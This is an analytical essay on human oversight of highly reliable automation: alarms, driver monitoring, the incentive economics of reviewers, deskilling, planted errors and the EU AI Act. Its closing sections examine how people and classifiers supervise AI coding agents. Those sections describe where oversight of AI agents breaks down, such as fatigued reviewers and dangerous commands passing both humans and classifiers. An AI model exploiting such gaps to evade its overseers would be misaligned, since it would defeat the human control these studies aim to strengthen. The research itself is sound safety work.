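A person who can check an alarm has an option besides obeying or ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 students who could call up an image of each container, which always showed whether it was faulty. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where only 10% of alarms were real, students most often checked, and none ignored nearly all of the alarms. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group where 90% of alarms were real. When alarms were usually right, students often accepted them without checking.

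The students with the worst alarms checked more often than the experiment's payoffs justified. A check took about eight seconds. In the first experiment, students in the groups with less reliable alarms had placed an order worth 1.5 points about every ten seconds, so a check took time worth a little over one point. When 10% of alarms are real, a student who ignores them all earns an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2, or 1.6 points, per alarm. Checking raises this to 2 points, a gain of only 0.4. When half of the alarms are real, ignoring them earns nothing on average, so checking gains 2 points, which is well worth the time. The students seem to have treated a miss as worse than a false alarm, although it lost them no more points. In a real plant, a miss probably would be worse.

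Making the check take nearly twice as long reduced checking only slightly. Giving students a third task reduced it more, and they then ignored most of the alarms when 10% were real. People who willingly check alarms when they have little else to do may therefore drop that check first when they get busy, which is also when a fault could be harder to deal with.

People also need to lose little by checking an alarm, compared with what they gain when it is real. In Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, 60 students operated a simulated drill and could switch windows to see whether a cart was ready. They answered about 97% of alarms, whichever of four alarm systems they had. They lost 3 points for each second away from the drill and earned 100 for catching a full cart, so a two-second look gained points on average if more than 6% of alarms were real. If only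 about 1% were real, as with the detector in the opening example, the same look would lose points on average.

Schuler's analysis of 22 studies suggests that people switch from checking alarms to following them without checking when about 70% are real, though the figures on checking come from only three publications. Alarms for very rare faults will almost always be below that level, so designers should expect people to check them, or to ignore them if checking is difficult. A good alarm display would put the evidence next to the alarm. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty would have been more useful if it had compared the GPS with the Loran-C receiver and shown both positions.

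### Graded alarms and displays of confidence

Designers can also make the alarm more informative. A likelihood alarm has two or more levels, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. The table shows what happens if the detector in the opening example gives a red alarm when the evidence passes its strict setting and an amber one when the evidence passes only the looser setting.

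| Signal | Minutes per million | Faults among them | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 162 | 81 | 1 in 2 |
| Amber | 9,936 | 18 | 1 in 552 |
| None | 989,902 | 1 | 1 in 990,000 |

Two alert levels let users respond immediately to red alerts and take a quick look at amber ones when they have time, whereas a single alarm would force them to treat all 10,098 alerts alike. But the detector is no better at telling faults from normal operation. If users learn to ignore amber alerts, they will miss 19 faults out of 100, as they would with a single strict alarm.

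Experiments with graded alarms have had mixed results. Schuler describes a 1988 study by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, in which a four-level alarm helped people only when their other task was difficult. The study had very few participants, though each did thousands of trials. In 2017, Kingsley Fletcher and colleagues found that a graded alarm in a simulated submarine search changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at distinguishing targets. Manzey and colleagues cite later work in which graded alarms clearly improved decisions when people had no other evidence. That is plausible, since the grading adds least when users can easily check for themselves.

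A machine can also display its confidence continuously. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its confidence at each moment. Those who saw its confidence had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to try a different response when their first one wasn't working. A continuous display can help a pilot decide which advice to reject, whereas knowing only that the aid is right 80% of the time doesn't.

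Such a display is useful only if the confidence it shows is accurate. If a machine is wrong half the time when it displays 95%, pilots would do better to ignore the number. Designers can test accuracy by comparing displayed confidence with actual results, but for rare failures they face the same shortage of data as anyone else measuring a very low failure rate.

### Alerts for places where failures cluster

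An alarm is more likely to be real where faults are more common. Suppose that half of the faults in the opening example occur in only 1% of the minutes, perhaps in an area with GPS jamming. The base rate there is 1 in 200, and with the same detector, about one alarm in three is real. Everywhere else, only about one alarm in 200 is real. The designer could therefore use the looser setting in the jamming area and the stricter one elsewhere, but the detector would then miss more of the faults that occur outside known problem areas.

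Another possible advantage of alerts tied to conditions is that people can see why they occur. Lees and Lee tested collision warnings with 64 drivers in a simulator. In two groups, only 5 of the 17 warnings concerned a real threat. The other 12 came at random in one group, while in the other they were triggered by something visible, such as a parking vehicle, that didn't require the driver to act. Random false alarms reduced drivers' trust and their response to later warnings, but unnecessary alarms with a visible cause encouraged both. Since the warnings were right equally often in the two groups, people must judge an alarm by more than how often it is right.

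A driver-assistance system could apply the same idea by alerting the driver to watch closely before a motorway exit or roadworks. Lees and Lee did not test this, because their warnings were about other vehicles, not the car's own limitations. The system would only have to recognize places where faults are likely, not detect the faults themselves. But engineers can list only the places they know about, and many of the rare failures will happen elsewhere.

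### Faults that the detector misses

All of these alarms work poorly when a detector misses a silent failure. A graded alarm shows no colour, a confidence display still shows high confidence, and nothing prompts the user to look at the raw evidence. An alert tied to a known trouble spot may still prompt a look, but only by luck, if the fault happens there.

The position alarm on the Royal Majesty could not have detected the loose cable at any setting, because both positions it compared came from the same compass and speed log. A more sensitive setting would only have produced more alarms during ordinary GPS errors.

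A detector's published hit rate can conceal this problem, because engineers usually measure it on faults they already know how to produce. Suppose the detector in the opening example cannot sense 10% of real faults. It would then miss about 11 of every 100 faults instead of 1, and the chance that a fault is present when the alarm is silent would rise from about 1 in 990,000 to 1 in 91,000. Users would barely notice, because the alarm would sound nearly as often as before.

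The only protection against such faults is evidence that does not depend on the detector, such as a second receiver that uses different signals. A person or another machine also has to compare the two sources without waiting for an alarm, which is a reason to keep simple, scheduled checks even when the alarms are very good.

### Reminders to pay attention

Driver-monitoring alerts respond to signs that the driver isn't paying attention, whether or not anything is wrong with the car. Some cars measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the head or eyes. If the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away for too long, the car gives a reminder, which usually becomes louder or more insistent if the driver doesn't respond.

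Rarity is much less of a problem for alerts about driver inattention, because inattention is far more common than a dangerous fault. If drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, and a monitor detects 90% of inattentive moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, nearly half of its alerts will be correct. The harder problem is that the monitor measures only an outward sign of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or look at the road while thinking about something else.

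In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a month-long study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot. Over about 12,000 miles, they received 3,858 attention reminders, roughly half of them when they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the car to detect. The drivers learned to respond quickly, so fewer reminders escalated after the first week. But as they got used to the system, they also did more non-driving activities around the time of the reminders and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after the alerts stopped. In this small group, the reminders reliably got drivers to move the wheel but were much less successful at keeping them engaged.

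In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but some drivers still hit the obstacle. An eye-tracking camera would not have detected a problem with these drivers in the seconds before the crash.

Reminders could still prevent many crashes, since a driver who is looking at the road has some chance of seeing a hazard. In Mountain View, for example, a camera might have caught the driver looking at his phone. But having hands on the wheel doesn't show that a driver is paying attention, so to find out whether reminders restore attention, researchers would have to compare how well drivers catch the car's errors after a reminder with how well similar drivers catch them without one.

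### Asking a tired reviewer for approval

Some alerts are requests for permission. Companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands. A common safeguard is a guard program that scores each proposed action for risk and either allows it or sends it to a human reviewer. Sending more actions to the reviewer does not necessarily make the system safer, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

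*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what could happen if reviewers get tired. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore falls to 20% after about 65 reviews and approves most of the dangerous actions that come later.

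Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand, with risk scores from a language model. If the guard sent too few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones went ahead without review, but if it sent too many, the reviewer was too tired to catch the dangerous ones.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
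|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending reviewers every action let more dangerous ones through than sending them about two thirds. This result comes from a model, not measurements of human fatigue, and Turan says it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model also doesn't include the mistakes real reviewers make when fresh or their ability to recover during a break.

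The set of actions is also unusual, because Turan chose many difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would spend nearly all their effort on harmless requests, so the exact percentages in the table are of little use for deciding what a guard should do in that case.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, sending more actions for review would never hurt under Turan's formula, because the extra reviews would come too late to affect the important ones. But an agent often can't continue until it gets an answer, so the reviewer may have to take requests as they arrive.

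## What can human oversight achieve when the machine is nearly always right?

Reviewing an AI agent's actions is a different job from driving with a navigator. The driver benefits from every trip when the navigator is right, and may sensibly accept an occasional wrong turn in return for not having to check. The reviewer's approval of a harmless action makes no difference, because the agent would have taken it anyway. The reviewer is useful only when the agent is wrong, and only if they notice the error and act on it.

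Counting how often overseers are right is therefore a poor way to judge them. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a security guard in a building that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is now right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be just as accurate. Suppose he hears 1,000 noises and one of them is a robber. He is right about 999 but misses the robber. A second guard investigates every noise, catches the robber and calls the police by mistake five times. The second guard is the only one worth employing, even though he is right about only 995 noises.

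Alexander also worries that such experts create false confidence. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 0.1% chance may ask several experts, hear them all say it won't happen, and lower the estimate to 0.001%. If the experts were all following the rock's rule, their agreement was not evidence, because an approval that comes whether or not something is wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1. A company that drops other safeguards because a person signs off on everything may be less safe than it would be with no overseer.

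Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that the guard may be doing his job well. Even while he solves a crossword, thieves know that the building has a guard, the insurer may want one, and anybody who walks in has to get past him. He can also reasonably start by assuming that a noise is the wind, as long as he would still react to breaking glass. Mowshowitz also defends another of Alexander's characters, a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. In 40 years she would see about 160,000 patients. If she misses three cancers, one of them untreatable, testing everybody would mean testing about 80,000 people for each life saved, with many false alarms.

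The doctor's defence depends on the cost of testing, as in the checking rule, not on her accuracy. The guard's defence is that his presence can deter burglars. This applies less well to machines, since an officer's presence on the bridge of the Royal Majesty could not have stopped an antenna cable from coming loose. Apart from satisfying an insurer or a regulator, a person who oversees a navigator or an autopilot is useful only if they catch failures.

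### Why vigilance gets more expensive

An employer who needs a vigilant overseer may be unable to afford one. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates Bastani and Cachon's model in a more general form.

An AI produces outputs that are wrong with probability *p*. An employee can pass each output on unread or spend time and effort *c* reviewing it. A review catches an error with probability *q*. The employer can see only whether the final output is right, not how carefully the employee checked it, so the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct output.

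An employee who passes everything on earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, or (1 − *p*) × *R* per output on average. An employee who reviews everything earns (1 − *p* + *p* × *q*) × *R* − *c*. Reviewing is therefore worth the employee's effort only if

*p* × *q* × *R* > *c*, or *R* > *c* / (*p* × *q*).

This is the checking rule with the bonus in place of the loss. When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be ten times larger. The employer also has to pay it on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct whether or not anyone reviewed it.

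In the table, a review takes a minute, worth 30 cents, and catches 90% of errors. An error that gets through costs the employer $10,000.

| AI's error rate | Average saving from a review | Employee's cost | Bonus needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $90 | 30 cents | $33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9 | 30 cents | $333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 cents | 30 cents | $3,333 |

Reviewing saves more than it costs at all three error rates, so an owner who did the work personally would review every output. An employer would pay for reviews only at the highest error rate. At 1 in 1,000, the employer would have to spend $333 to save $9. An employee with a more realistic bonus of $1 would earn an extra 0.09 cents by doing a review that costs 30 cents, so it is rational for the employee to skip it, even though each skipped review costs the employer $9 on average.

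The result depends on the rule that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine the employee $333 for each error that got through, a careful employee would lose only about 3 cents per output on average, and the threat would motivate the same effort as the bonus. But as the AI improves, the fine needed soon exceeds what an ordinary employee could pay. The model also leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of dismissal. Many people check carefully without a bonus for each correct item, so the model shows only that pay tied to accuracy won't produce vigilance. But Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

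Spot checks do not solve the problem if the employer still pays for accuracy. An employer who checks one output in ten, and pays only for those, needs a bonus ten times as large, so the average cost is the same. Yin and colleagues prove that no pay formula based only on accuracy can stop the cost from growing without limit as errors become rarer.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, an employer may delay the new AI, use it without effective oversight and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

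### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell’Acqua (2022) found some support for deliberately choosing a worse AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

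Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or all of the time. He told them how accurate their system was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications. The table covers the other 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the groups with AI are estimates, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

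| AI | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI made slightly better decisions than those with the 85% system, but the one-percentage-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was larger, and on the border of statistical significance, on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence. It is much clearer that they spent longer on each application. But recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long as those with no AI, so it is not obvious that the better AI made anyone less attentive. The worse one may have made people work harder than usual.

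The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also puzzling. If "following" means making the same yes-or-no decision, the recruiters with the 75% system must have overruled nearly all of its mistakes and about a third of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time without a recruiter. The recruiters lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. With the 75% system, they added almost nothing to accuracy. An employer who wanted good decisions should therefore have used the better AI without recruiters. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as with different percentages.

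The experiment is weak evidence about rare failures, since even its better AI was wrong on about one application in seven. Later work supports the idea that people try less hard when an AI seems sure, but suggests a different remedy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts online with AI predictions. The participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its prediction, though showing them the prediction had a negligible benefit. Moehring and others had also found that AI assistance barely changed radiologists' average performance. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of those radiologists, according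 to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

Dividing the cases this way also makes vigilance cheaper. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and 90% of its errors fall among the 1% of outputs about which it is least confident. If the employee reviews only that 1%, 9% of the outputs they see are wrong, and the necessary bonus drops from $333 to less than $4. The remaining errors, about 1 in 10,000 of the other outputs, go through unchecked. The policy works only as well as the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes, so it gives no protection against mistakes the AI makes confidently.

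### The skill to take over

An overseer who notices a failure still has to deal with it, and automation makes this harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running chemical plants and similar processes, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with a few difficult tasks and little practice at any of them.

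Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few moves, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong. The operator will also know less about the current state of the process than someone who has been running it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time for that.

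Bainbridge also saw in 1983 that making operators keep a log would not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In 1995, the officers of the Royal Majesty recorded the ship's GPS position every hour without noticing that it was wrong.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. She suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift, or practice in a simulator where that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general problem-solving as well as responses to particular failures.

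*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns part of her argument into a formula. Let *h* be the share of cases in which a person does the work without decisive help from the AI, and π the AI's failure rate. Engaged work builds skill at a rate φ × π × *h*, because in the basic model people learn only from cases where the AI fails. Skill fades at a rate γ × (1 − *h*). To keep their skill, people must do at least this share of the work themselves:

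*h* = γ / (φ × π + γ).

If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% for an AI that fails in 10% of cases, 91% for one that fails in 1%, and 99% for one that fails in 0.1%. *The Institutional Window* gives a share of more than nine cases in ten for radiologists, which would remove most of the reason for buying the AI.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that only failures teach anything. As its defenders note, the required share still rises with reliability as long as checking a correct output teaches less than handling a failure, but the effect can be much smaller. If a correct case teaches a tenth as much as a failure, the required share in this example never exceeds 50%. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then learns the diagnosis probably learns at least that much from it. The formula is better evidence that practice must be deliberate than that people need to do nearly everything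 by hand.

### Planting failures on purpose

Paying employees for accuracy does not motivate them to oversee the AI carefully, because a careless employee also produces correct outputs. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer replace a few of the AI's outputs with known errors and pay a bonus for each one the employee corrects, which only a careful employee can do.

Suppose one output in 50 is a planted error, and the costs are as in the table of bonuses. Reviewing is then worth the employee's effort if 1/50 × 0.9 × the bonus is more than 30 cents, so a bonus of about $17 is enough, whatever the AI's own error rate. A careful employee earns the bonus on 1.8% of outputs, so the employer pays an average of 30 cents per output, which equals the cost of the employee's effort.

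If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, a reward of $3,333 for each real error would cost the same on average as the smaller rewards for planted errors. But an employee who reviewed one output a minute would wait about 185 hours for each reward, compared with less than an hour for a planted error. In the *Click Or Skip* experiments, people cared more about how often checking paid off than about its average return, so the small, frequent rewards would probably work better.

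Planted errors also let an employer measure *q*, which is almost impossible to measure otherwise. After 10,000 outputs, the employer could judge the overseer on about 200 planted errors but only one real one. If the overseer caught 90% of the planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be within about four percentage points of 90%.

Airports have used planted threats for many years. Their software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener soon afterwards whether they caught it. The best support for this practice comes from laboratory research. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways of overcoming the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets because they are rare. Most failed, but brief retraining periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable standard of evidence when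 targets were rare.

Results from real checkpoints are less reassuring. In 2015, undercover testers got mock explosives or weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results, even though screeners were by then used to planted images. The comparison is imperfect, because testers also hid things under their clothes, where bag X-rays could not reveal them. But it illustrates how narrow the benefit of planted failures can be, since they train people to find the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, and rare failures are largely of other kinds.

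Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. That loss of trust is a serious problem if the overseer also uses the machine, since a pilot who knew that one altitude reading in 50 was false would have to fly differently. It matters much less if the overseer only reviews outputs before they take effect, provided that the employer reliably removes any planted error the reviewer misses.

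### When to use something other than a watcher

Continuous supervision makes sense when failures are fairly common and a person can see them coming and has time to react. The driver-assistance systems that made an error every 8 miles met at least the first condition. Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. That may be too pessimistic for some tasks, but it is a good reason to keep shifts short and give the watcher something to do.

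Random audits are better at finding a lasting defect than at preventing a single disaster. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong. An auditor who checks a random 1% will find about one error, and the rest will do their harm undetected. But if a faulty update raises the error rate to 1 in 100, the same audit will find about 100 errors, and the first should appear within the first few hundred decisions the auditor checks. Audits therefore work well when errors are reversible or individually small, as in processing invoices, and badly when one error can sink a ship.

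A second machine can check every output without lapses in attention. Suppose two systems are each wrong once in 1,000 outputs, independently of each other. They will disagree on about two outputs in 1,000, and the first will be wrong in about half of those. A person who sees only the disagreements therefore has good reason to look closely at each one. Both systems will be wrong on the same output only about once in a million. This check works only if the systems' errors are independent, and the errors in the two positions that the Royal Majesty's alarm compared were not.

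A machine that stops when it detects a possible fault doesn't need anyone to take over quickly. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, which is possible in a paper mill but not in an aircraft in flight. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever the expense, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Stopping can also cause problems, as when hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco. And it depends on the machine detecting the fault, which doesn't happen in a silent failure.

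An employer should consider removing an overseer who rarely catches errors or who overrules the machine mostly when it is right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done the latter with the 85% system. But the machine must then be safe enough on its own. Taking the safety driver out of Uber's test car in Tempe would not have helped, because the software couldn't handle a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. A machine that needs an overseer isn't ready for use if nobody can oversee it reliably.

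### What the law asks of overseers

Legislators have mostly chosen to keep human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of Article 14 as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

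The Act also requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard. The on-screen reminders in Skitka's experiment did not help, and someone who knows about automation bias can still skip a review because it costs 30 cents and earns a fraction of a cent.

Article 14 does not say what share of failures an overseer has to catch. A company could therefore give its staff training and a stop button without ever finding out whether they notice failures. A strict regulator could ask for more, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. One way to show that it is would be to plant failures and measure how many the staff catch.

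Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks that, according to the evidence, people can't do. Such policies may do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that any proposed oversight works. Only then could the public review and approve the plan.

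Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that err fairly often, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. People who can't correct frequent errors are unlikely to do better with rare ones, so the criticism probably applies with more force to very reliable machines. It applies less to overseers who don't work case by case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers review results over days or weeks and change the system. An error that a reviewer meets once in a career may occur 100 times a month across a whole company, and an analyst with all the records has a much better chance of noticing it. The analyst can't prevent the first harm, so systemic oversight can't replace a safe stop where a single failure would be catastrophic.

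### Supervising AI agents

AI agents turn many ordinary users into overseers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that a person running an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. They want the agent to finish quickly, but as overseers they are supposed to slow it down. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and they recommend deliberate pauses, rotation of reviewers and regular practice without AI.

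For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. The users generally checked important work, but let low-value work through when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. Some relaxed their checks deliberately. Others did so without noticing, and one said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another became careful again only after finding that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

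The same team then gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

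Feedback seems to have helped. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the effect is real, an employer who plants failures to keep reviewers alert will have to plant them often. A third of the tasks had a silent defect, so people who see one only once in thousands of tasks would probably do worse.

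Data from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't prove that they aren't paying attention. If 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a useless one, like Alexander's guard, would approve 100%. The approval rate can't be used to distinguish between them because it mostly reflects the harmless cases.

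A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports the results of one that Anthropic published. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a program that judges whether each command is safe, stopped 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. Turan's model of reviewer fatigue assumed this kind of decline, but these testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

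Anthropic has made the classifier the default for most of its paying users, and says the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The company sells the product and gains when agents run longer without interruption, so outside tests would be valuable. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for the choice of test commands to explain all of it. For single commands, an independent automatic check seems a much better safeguard than a person who clicks "approve". The 11% the classifier let through would still be a serious problem if agents often attempted such commands.

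In about 20% of sessions, new users let Claude Code run without approving each step, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to an Anthropic study republished in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to have switched from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but neither an interruption rate nor an approval rate shows how many of the agent's errors people missed.

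More encouragingly for human oversight, Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with about 3% of its individual requests. People who read a plan can compare it with what they wanted, which they know better than any classifier does, and they find something to change often enough to make reading it worthwhile. Other checks are still needed because an agent can depart from a good plan at any step, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.
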